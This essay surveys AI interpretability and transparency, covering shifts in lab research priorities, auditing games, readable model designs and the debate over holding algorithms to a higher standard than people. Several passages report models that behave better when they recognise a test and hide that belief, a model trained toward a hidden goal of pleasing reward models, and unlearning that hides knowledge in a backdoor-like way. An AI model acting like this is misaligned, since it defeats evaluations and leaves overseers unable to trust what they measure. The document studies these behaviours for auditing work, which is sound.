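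Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the harmful-request experiment showed. Marks argued that even if an autoencoder listed every concept in a model perfectly, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment tested a guess about what makes classifiers robust and gives little evidence about whether the feature list is complete. The objection is good, but it doesn't explain why the reconstruction lost useful information. Nanda, who heads the DeepMind team, replied that the experiment was only one of several disappointments, and that uses for autoencoders would be easier to find if they were as good as people had hoped.

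In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering "still feel[s] far out of reach". The errors in autoencoder reconstructions showed no sign of going away, and backup parts made the results of ablation harder to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of text and calls to other software, so a single pass through the network explained less of what they did. The team now prefers to choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it works.

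Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had uncovered a problem that the ordinary tests missed, even though they understood very little of the model's internals. The 8% is not a reliable estimate of the model's behaviour in real use, since the subtraction only partly removed its recognition of tests and may have had side effects.

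Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but over the past year has shifted towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey presents the shift as a response to urgent needs. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more of that reasoning.

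Some readers of DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the change was a mistake. One commenter asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin pursuing only ideas with a foreseeable benefit within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small practical steps. The two teams' decisions are evidence of what experienced researchers expect to achieve soon, but they don't show that a complete account is impossible.

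### Auditing games

Perhaps the fairest test of partial understanding is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes such a test, which Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it did not belong. Further training gave the model a hidden goal of doing whatever reward models score highly. Four teams that did not know about the goal then investigated the model.

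The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success is not clear evidence for the value of looking inside the model. They used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the data. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model, was a good baseline. Only one team lacked access to both the data and the weights, and it could have failed for other reasons. The game shows that outsiders who see only a model's replies may miss what better-equipped investigators find, but it does not show how much of the advantage came from the weights.

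*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents with baseline tools, and they could succeed without seeing the training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method also found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

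The neuron-based audits from autumn 2026 are another example of how examining a model's internals can correct a behavioural score. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check that it does badly on a quiz about the subject. A low score alone cannot show whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden. When Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of such models with those of the originals, most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge, in some cases through something like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's behaviour when a certain kind of input appears.

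Comparing a model with its earlier version makes the search much easier, because investigators can concentrate on what changed. They can't do this if the fault arose during the model's original training, because there is no healthy version to compare. Planted goals may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, as the results of Karvonen and colleagues suggested.

### Automated research and a theory of learning

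Optimists argue that even though networks have so many parts, people need not do the work of studying them all. Cammarata wants researchers to study networks directly and use AI agents to run far more experiments than a human team could, as Tigges and colleagues have begun to do with their neuron descriptions.

If an agent needed ten minutes to label each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one agent would take roughly nine years, and a thousand agents would finish in just over three days. A complete list of labels is therefore feasible for models of this size. Studying interactions would take far longer, because the neurons form about 105 billion pairs. At ten minutes a pair, the same thousand agents would need about 2,000 years. The neurons in most pairs hardly affect each other, so agents could skip those pairs if they had a reliable way to identify them, but many behaviours involve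 far more than two neurons.

Automation also shifts part of the work to checking what the agents write. Testing predictions on new inputs is a good check, and agents can run those tests too. This works best for common behaviour, because there are plenty of inputs to test.

A second hope is that a theory could make much of the detail unnecessary. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging and call it learning mechanics. They point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, to simple laws that relate a network's performance to its size, and to patterns that recur across very different networks. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information, since anyone training a network can record every weight at every step. Physics has often coped with complexity by describing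 a system as a whole, as the ideal gas law does.

Such a theory could strengthen the case for transparency in a way that inspecting parts cannot. If it showed that a certain kind of training never produces a certain kind of mechanism, nobody would have to search a network part by part for that mechanism. But Simon and colleagues say that the theory should not aim to describe everything, and that the research behind it favours accurate predictions about the average case over strict limits on the worst case. Someone worried about a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations needs those limits. The theory may eventually help interpretability researchers decide where to look and what to expect, and Simon and colleagues hope for such a partnership.

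Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. No result since then rules this out, but the models have kept changing while researchers study them.

### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

An investigator needs only one good example to show that a model has a fault. The researchers who audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ignore nearly everything in the network and still be right that it behaved worse than its tests suggested. But proving that a model has no fault of a certain kind requires an argument that covers every input, including those nobody will ever try. Most of interpretability's successes are findings from examples, though people who argue for transparency often treat them as progress towards that kind of proof.

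A proof does not always require a full explanation. If a thousand unexplained parts could each change a score by at most 0.001, together they could change it by at most 1. If the safe answer always led by more than 1, the network would still give it whatever those parts did. Mathematicians can calculate such limits for small networks, but in deep ones the possible changes usually build up from layer to layer until the limits are too loose to be useful. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

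Even without a proof, an audit that finds nothing is evidence that a model has no fault, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the audit detects faults that exist. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 have a hidden goal, and an audit that finds 90% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. It catches 180 of the 200 and passes the other 820 models, 20 of which have a hidden goal. Passing the audit therefore lowers the chance that a model has a hidden goal from 20% to about 2.4%. But researchers can measure this detection rate only on models in which they have planted the goals themselves. If the audit finds only 30% of the goals that arise in ordinary training, it misses 140 of the 200, and a model that passes still has about a 15% chance of having a hidden goal.

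## Networks built to be readable

People can build a model whose workings they can follow from the start, instead of explaining a finished network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should do this whenever a wrong decision could seriously harm someone.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin first argues that an imitation of a model, such as a LIME surrogate, could replace the model if the two matched on every input, and is otherwise sometimes wrong. Afroogh and colleagues later built their dilemma on this point. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can't trust either the explanation or the model it explains.

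Someone who can run the model can at least check whether it and its imitation agree about a particular person. But they may use different information to make the same prediction. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both facts are correlated with race, so an imitation that used race could make nearly the same predictions. Defendants who read the imitation would wrongly conclude that the model predicted an arrest because they were black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

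Counterfactuals don't imitate the model, so the argument about imitations doesn't apply to them. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help people combine the model's output with facts the model lacks. COMPAS, for example, doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see how the score is calculated has no good way to decide how much to adjust it.

The case for readable models also depends on how accurate they are. London thinks doctors should not give up accuracy for an explanation. Rudin thinks people rarely have to choose between the two, and reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

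### A rule list and the COMPAS score

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to give each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared it with short lists of rules. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and tried to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their program usually produced this list or a close variant:

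1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The program looks for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + 0.005 × number of rules

A rule is therefore worth adding only if it corrects at least half a percent of the training cases, or about 31 people here. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but the program can drop an unfinished list once it proves that no completion of it would beat the best list found so far. In about a minute, it proved that it had found the best list of this kind for the training data.

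On people whose records the program had not used, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. A COMPAS score of 5 or more was counted as a prediction of a new charge. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test groups, so the difference is too small to favor either one. Eight other methods did about equally well, including random forests, which combine many decision trees.

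The test reduces a ten-point score to yes or no, which discards distinctions that a judge might use. COMPAS is also not a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The comparison with COMPAS is therefore evidence that secrecy did not improve accuracy. The tie with random forests is better evidence that complexity did not improve it either, though Angelino and colleagues did not test a deep network.

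A readable model can still be a poor one. Both COMPAS and the lists were wrong about a third of the time, and both raised more false alarms about black defendants than about white ones. The list makes a possible reason for this gap easier to see, because its third rule counts prior offences, and black defendants in the data had 4.4 on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A defence lawyer could also easily see that the list predicts a new charge for a woman of 21 with three prior offences but not for a woman of 20 with the same record, and could ask the court to justify the difference.

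Short lists also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three entries, the chance is 3%.

### Where accuracy holds up

The evidence that readable models can match opaque ones is strongest for data tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed problems in the data that the team could fix. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked for black boxes with explanations, but a readable model did just as well.

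Rudin suggests that this is because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. D'Amour and colleagues saw this abundance of good models as a problem, but Rudin sees it as an opportunity because people can choose the one they understand. Rudin's explanation is a conjecture, though, and a large collection of good models might not contain a readable one. Rudin's examples also date from 2018 or earlier.

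Images are harder because the brightness of a single pixel means very little. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures and adds up the similarities to classify it. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But the comparison happens in a layer at the end of an ordinary deep network, so a person can see which parts the network matched but not how it computed their similarity.

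For language, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that readable designs typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. The gap depends on how much of the network the designers try to make readable.

### Concept-bottleneck models

A concept-bottleneck model works in two steps. Given an X-ray, the first part of the network scores concepts that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs. The second part uses only those scores to predict how severe the patient's arthritis is. Suppose it computes

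severity = 2 × bone spurs + 1 × narrowed joint

If the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the predicted severity is 2.3. A doctor who sees no bone spurs can change the 0.9 to 0, and the prediction falls to 0.5.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that concept bottleneck models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. Their main drawback is that somebody has to label the concepts in each training example as well as the right answer. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out that these concept labels may not exist for a given task.

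The labels can also mislead. A score can take any value between 0 and 1, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.93 may come to carry information that has nothing to do with bone spurs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The arithmetic would correctly show how much this concept affected the answer, but the name would leave out the part about gender. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter design in which the concept must also predict the number that represents it, which leaves less room for extra information. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, though that test relied on post-hoc methods, which have their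 own problems.

### A language model with a concept layer

In February 2026 a company released a language model with 8 billion parameters that uses this idea. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls it the first inherently interpretable language model. To get around the shortage of labels, the company built a system that automatically tagged more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model's final step, a concept layer rewrites the activations as a sum:

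activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts have labels, while the unknown ones, which are three times as numerous, are directions the model learned without labels. Because the final step is a weighted sum, every candidate token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

In the version trained to follow instructions, concepts account for 89% of the total size of these contributions. But this figure includes both known and unknown concepts, and the unknown ones are directions that nobody has named, so they explain little. Removing the remainder would raise the figure to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because the model did noticeably worse without it. The split also covers only the final step. The layers that determine which concepts apply still form a large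 transformer, and the researchers say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

They compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size. The two columns show average scores on different sets of tests, so they are comparable only within a column:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
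| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The gap may also have causes other than readability. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, and Steerling's first round of training included little mathematics or code. In a fairer test, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. Those with the layer performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet run the same comparison on a model close to the leading ones in capability.

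The researchers could read some concepts in an early version of Steerling but could not use them to control it. When they added a concept's own direction to the model, about a third of the concepts never became active, whatever strength they used. They had to train the model further to respond.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the entire computation easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A zero weight amounts to no connection, so each neuron has only a few, which limits how widely a concept can be spread across neurons.

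For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform the task while every other part of the model stayed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the model must close the quotation. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

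Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a high enough average indicates a list inside another list. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, and the model would close both. Among 40 tokens, the same two brackets would give only 0.05, and the model would wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism, because their prediction concerned inputs outside the original task.

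The researchers studied three circuits in this detail, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. The researchers do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

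Progress since then has been modest. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But Barez and colleagues report that keeping these models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still hard. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a different design that has reached the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with a modest loss of performance.

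Sparse models may be more useful as guides to ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used the bridges to transfer the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

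### Barring opaque models

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. The rule would not require anyone to give up accuracy, so even someone who shares London's view could accept it.

One objection is that a company can hardly charge for every prediction if its whole model fits on an index card. Rudin accepts that a rule applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. Others worry that people would game a published model. Rudin answers that if a credit score is well designed, raising it should mean becoming a better borrower. That is true only if the score is based on things that make people more likely to repay, not just things that correlate with repayment.

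"Equally well" is also hard to define. In Broward County, the half-point difference between the lists and COMPAS was smaller than the variation between test groups, and two models that perform equally well in one county may not do so in another. A regulator would have to decide how large a difference counts and whose records to test on. It would also have to decide what counts as readable, since a seller might claim that a list of 1,000 rules does. Rudin says the standard varies by field.

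A company could also say that it had looked for a readable model and found none. Angelino and colleagues' program can prove that no better list exists among those it can build, but it can't rule out a good readable model of another kind. Rudin's weaker proposal partly addresses this by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. The stricter rule would hardly affect today's leading language models, since no readable model performs as well, but the weaker one would still require their developers to publish how much worse readable models perform.

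## Whether machines should be held to a higher standard than people

Rudin's rule would bar a lender from using a model nobody can understand when an understandable one performs as well. No similar rule applies to loan officers. A judge who refuses bail has to give reasons, but nobody examines the judge's brain to see whether those reasons produced the decision. If we accept people's stated reasons for such decisions, it may be inconsistent to ask more of a machine.

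### The argument against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan made this case in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). One of their targets was a committee of the UK House of Lords. In 2018 it had opposed any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if that meant delaying the use of neural networks. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

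1. Human decision-makers are opaque too. They often do not know what caused their decisions, and may make up reasons afterwards.
2. We accept their stated reasons as enough, even when the decision is serious.
3. Algorithms can supply reasons of the same kind.
4. The transparency we require should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
5. Regulators should therefore not demand an account of a model's architecture where a person's stated reasons would be enough.

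Zerilli and colleagues use "reasons of the same kind" to mean explanations from Dennett's intentional stance, which refer to what someone believed and wanted. "Mary stayed in because she is saving for a house" is a good explanation, and a description of Mary's neurons would not improve it. The nearest equivalent for an algorithm is a statement of which factors counted and what would have changed the result. A car insurer might tell a driver that night driving raised the price, and that keeping it to 10% of all driving would have earned the cheapest rate.

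Zerilli and colleagues object that critics compare algorithms with an idealised human. Real judges sometimes settle on the outcome that seems fair and then look for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was believable. Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation, and for high-stakes decisions they want regular independent reviews of the decision-maker, whether human or machine. They would also accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and fair than people.

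### What people know about their own reasons

The classic evidence for the first premise comes from experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977. In one, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns found a similar bias to the right.

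In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could remember the word pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, for example by saying that their mother used Tide. Half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without the cue, so some of these explanations were probably true, but neither the students nor the researchers could say which ones.

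People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being friendly, and half saw him being cold and intolerant. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most of the students who saw the cold one found them irritating. They said these traits had made them dislike him, but their dislike had made the traits seem irritating. A loan officer could make the same mistake about an applicant.

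Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so these experiments do not show how often people are wrong. However, the researchers' own guesses about what would influence the participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Without a controlled comparison, an outside observer may be no better at identifying the reasons for a choice than the person who made it.

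*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings experiment does not discredit introspection, because researchers have confused a decision process with the psychological causes behind it. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair seemed finer without knowing that its position made it seem so. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it supports the first premise more than it weakens it, because a rejected applicant wants to know about causes, such as whether an accent made the application seem weak.

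Later research used sleight of hand. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. They then secretly swapped the pictures and asked people to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the swap and justified a choice they had not made, which the researchers call choice blindness. According to The Psychologist, explanations of swapped and genuine choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence.

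In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, switching the contents of the containers before people sampled their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when cinnamon-apple jam was switched for bitter grapefruit, or mango-scented tea for Pernod-scented tea, they detected no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to investments and pensions.

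So a fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence that someone knows why they made a choice. But nobody in these studies was found to have wrongly explained their original choice. Picking a jam also differs from reviewing a loan application file, where an officer may consciously follow a written policy.

### How well people think they understand one another

Even if human decisions are opaque, people may not realise it. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked about 1,200 people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood a decision process. Some were asked about a human expert and others about an algorithm doing the same job. Half of each group first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people more realistic about what they know.

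| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending (judge) | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video job interview (recruiter) | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scan (radiologist) | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, but the gap shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19 after they tried to explain the judge's method. For the recruiter, a gap of 0.80 remained. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the same illusion of understanding about medical decisions in experiments with 2,699 people.

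Bonezzi and colleagues think that people infer how another person decides from how they would decide themselves. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Trying to explain the judge's method lowered the ratings by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. What participants were told did not significantly affect the illusion about the algorithm.

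The ratings measure how well members of the public feel they understand a judge, not how opaque the judge is. Someone may score low after the exercise because they know little about courts, and a judge could quickly explain what they are missing. The study is good evidence about why people worry less about human decisions than algorithmic ones, but it doesn't show that they should worry less about algorithms, since they could equally well worry more about judges.

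It is also not clear that people accept a human expert's word, as the second premise requires. The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* report three experiments on how much explanation people think a decision-maker should have to give. Participants wanted more explanation from algorithms, with averages between 5.66 and 5.79 on a seven-point scale, but they also wanted a good deal from people, with averages between 4.73 and 5.43.

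When people do accept a reason, their acceptance may be weak evidence that it is a good one. Zerilli and colleagues themselves cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone push in at a photocopier if the request ended "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for pushing in.

Bonezzi and colleagues warn that strict standards for algorithms could harm society if the algorithms are more accurate than the people they replace. The science writer Emma Young replies in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (2022) that this is an important "if". She adds that clear evidence that algorithms make better decisions in hiring, healthcare and punishment would do more to win over a sceptical public.

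### Four ways to attack the premises

Günther and Kasirzadeh describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard. In one, stated reasons are available but not enough. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to an automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down. The crash killed 189 people. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and acted accordingly. This explanation leaves out the most useful fact, that the system relied heavily on a single sensor. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than they could a brain's, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does.

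Zerilli and colleagues could answer that crash investigators also look beyond a pilot's stated reasons, to fatigue, training and the layout of the cockpit, so the standard is high for both people and machines. The example is also an easy one, because engineers had designed the stability system and investigators could examine that design.

The other situation contradicts the third premise. An image classifier might rely on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. No ordinary belief corresponds to this, so nobody can state the network's "reasons" in everyday terms. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only a design-level explanation is left. But if nobody knows what the quantity stands for, a description that includes it only repeats arithmetic the engineers already had. The example shows that some systems may be unable to meet either standard.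 That is a reason to be careful about using them, but it doesn't make their design any easier to explain.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the first premise, arguing that giving a reason changes the person who gives it. A recruiter who says they rejected someone for lack of experience takes on a commitment to act on that reason. If the recruiter then hires someone with less experience, colleagues will complain, and most people try to avoid such complaints by acting on the reasons they have given. A reason that was false when the recruiter first gave it can therefore become true of later decisions.

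Choice-blindness research gives this some support. People who had been handed the face they rejected, and had explained why they chose it, tended to pick that face when they chose between the same two pictures again. In a study of political opinions, people's views shifted after they saw a false record of their own answers. The shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

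A program such as LIME does not change the model it describes. In Peters's example, which reverses Rudin's, the model predicts reoffending from ethnicity but the explanation cites age. The explanation will keep being wrong about later defendants until an engineer notices. People who are used to human reasons may also trust the explanation because they assume there is a commitment behind it. They may trust it without even reading it. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found that merely believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense of understanding an algorithm.

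Peters is probably right about the difference, but its size is hard to judge. Sticking with a face differs from applying a stated criterion to new cases, and Peters knew of no study that compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Peters also argues that people's stated reasons must be fairly reliable because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But a recruiter who is put off by an accent can find some gap in experience in almost any application, and nobody will see an inconsistency. The argument also applies less well to language models than to LIME. A model that writes out its reasons before answering can be influenced by them, but usually only within that conversation, whereas a recruiter's commitment lasts.

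Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if machines are as transparent as people, this does not settle whether they should be held to the same standard, because the answer depends on what their hidden processes might do. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone and are familiar from long experience, whereas those in AI systems vary with the data and the goal, and change quickly. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because it interprets its instructions strangely, which no human official would do, however obscure their motives. A more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

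Calling human opacity "safe" overstates the case, since officials have done harm for reasons they kept to themselves. But Hill only needs it to be more predictable than the opacity of machines. We know roughly which prejudices to look for in a loan officer, but much less about what to look for in a network. Hill accepts that this difference would disappear if there were a single kind of opaque AI that changed as slowly as people do and we had observed it for as long. So the objection is to trusting new systems on the same terms as familiar ones, and it should weaken for any system that stays the same for decades.

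### Publishing what a system is for

The dispute so far offers two things to disclose, the reasons for a decision or the workings of the model. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose a third. By "design" they mean what the makers intended, which is different from the inner design that training produces. They want four things made public:

- **Value:** what goal the system serves, and what limits, such as fairness, its makers placed on it.
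- **Translation:** how the makers turned that goal into something a computer can measure.
- **Performance:** how well the system meets the goal, on what data, and who tested it and how.
- **Consistency:** proof that the same rule applies to everybody.

Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. It is easy to agree on that goal but harder to turn it into a rule for training the system. Suppose the vendor trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed terrorist and a wrongly stopped fan as one mistake each. If one person in a crowd of 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that lets everybody in makes one mistake and is 99.998% accurate. A system that catches the terrorist but also stops two innocent fans makes two mistakes, so it scores worse. Security experts would object to this rule as soon as they saw it, without needing to know anything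 about the network's layers.

Loi and colleagues think that explanations of single decisions cannot support this kind of debate, because whether a rule is fair depends on the pattern of its results over many cases. If a lender's model uses postcodes in a way that disadvantages an ethnic group, the explanation will include the postcode but not the group. Conversely, a model may use race to correct for unequal error rates, and an explanation that the result would have been different for someone of another race will make the model look unfair.

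They also answer the person who accepts the system in general but asks, "why can't you make an exception for me?" Drawing on John Rawls's account of fair procedures, they argue that if a rule has a justified goal, meets it well enough and applies to everyone, its decisions are justified even when some predictions turn out to be wrong. An exception for one person would be unfair to the rest, and exceptions for everyone who wanted one would defeat the rule's purpose. For the same reason, a company that retrains a model used for serious decisions should announce and justify the change.

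This is more practical than asking for an account of a network's inner design, because the makers already have most of the information. But it relies on tests, and a good test score does not show what the network has learned.

### A credit model used on millions of people

A lender might use a neural network to decide five million loan applications a year, work that 1,000 loan officers used to do. The network might turn down someone who would have repaid.

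Zerilli and colleagues would have the lender give a reason, such as "you have been in your job for less than a year", and submit to regular reviews because the stakes are high. This is roughly what the applicant needs, as long as the reason is true. Suppose the network relies on postcodes, and people in the postcodes it marks down also tend to change jobs often. The stated reason will look right in most cases. A loan officer who had given that reason might feel obliged to approve the same applicant a year later, but the network would still reject the application. To fix this, the lender can check each reason before sending it by rerunning the network with a longer job history, and promise to honour the result. The company would then provide the commitment that Peters finds missing from the software.

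Diagnosing other faults requires the kind of information that Günther and Kasirzadeh want. If a data supplier's system fails and the lender's software reads a blank income as zero, "your income is too low" correctly describes how the network treated the application, but it doesn't help an applicant who earns £40,000. Someone has to find out how the software handles blanks. That is a question about the design of the program around the network, so answering it doesn't require interpreting the network's neurons.

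Hill's worry is harder to address. A network might combine the type of phone, the hour of the application and the gaps between payments into a pattern that happens to identify people recovering from a long illness. No loan officer could have discriminated this way, and an auditor who compared men with women, or one ethnic group with another, would not notice. This is the best argument for looking inside the network, if the available methods can find such a combination.

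Design publicity would expose something that all these explanations leave out. Suppose the lender earns £500 from each loan that customers repay and loses £5,000 on each default. If p is the chance of default, a loan is worth making when

500 × (1 − p) > 5,000 × p

which means when p is below about 9.1%. The lender will therefore turn away people with a 10% risk, although nine out of ten of them would repay. If it also counted each wrongful refusal as a harm worth £500, the left-hand side would double and the limit would rise to about 16.7%. Everyone between the two limits is refused because of a choice about what to count. A list of the facts that lowered their score would not mention it.

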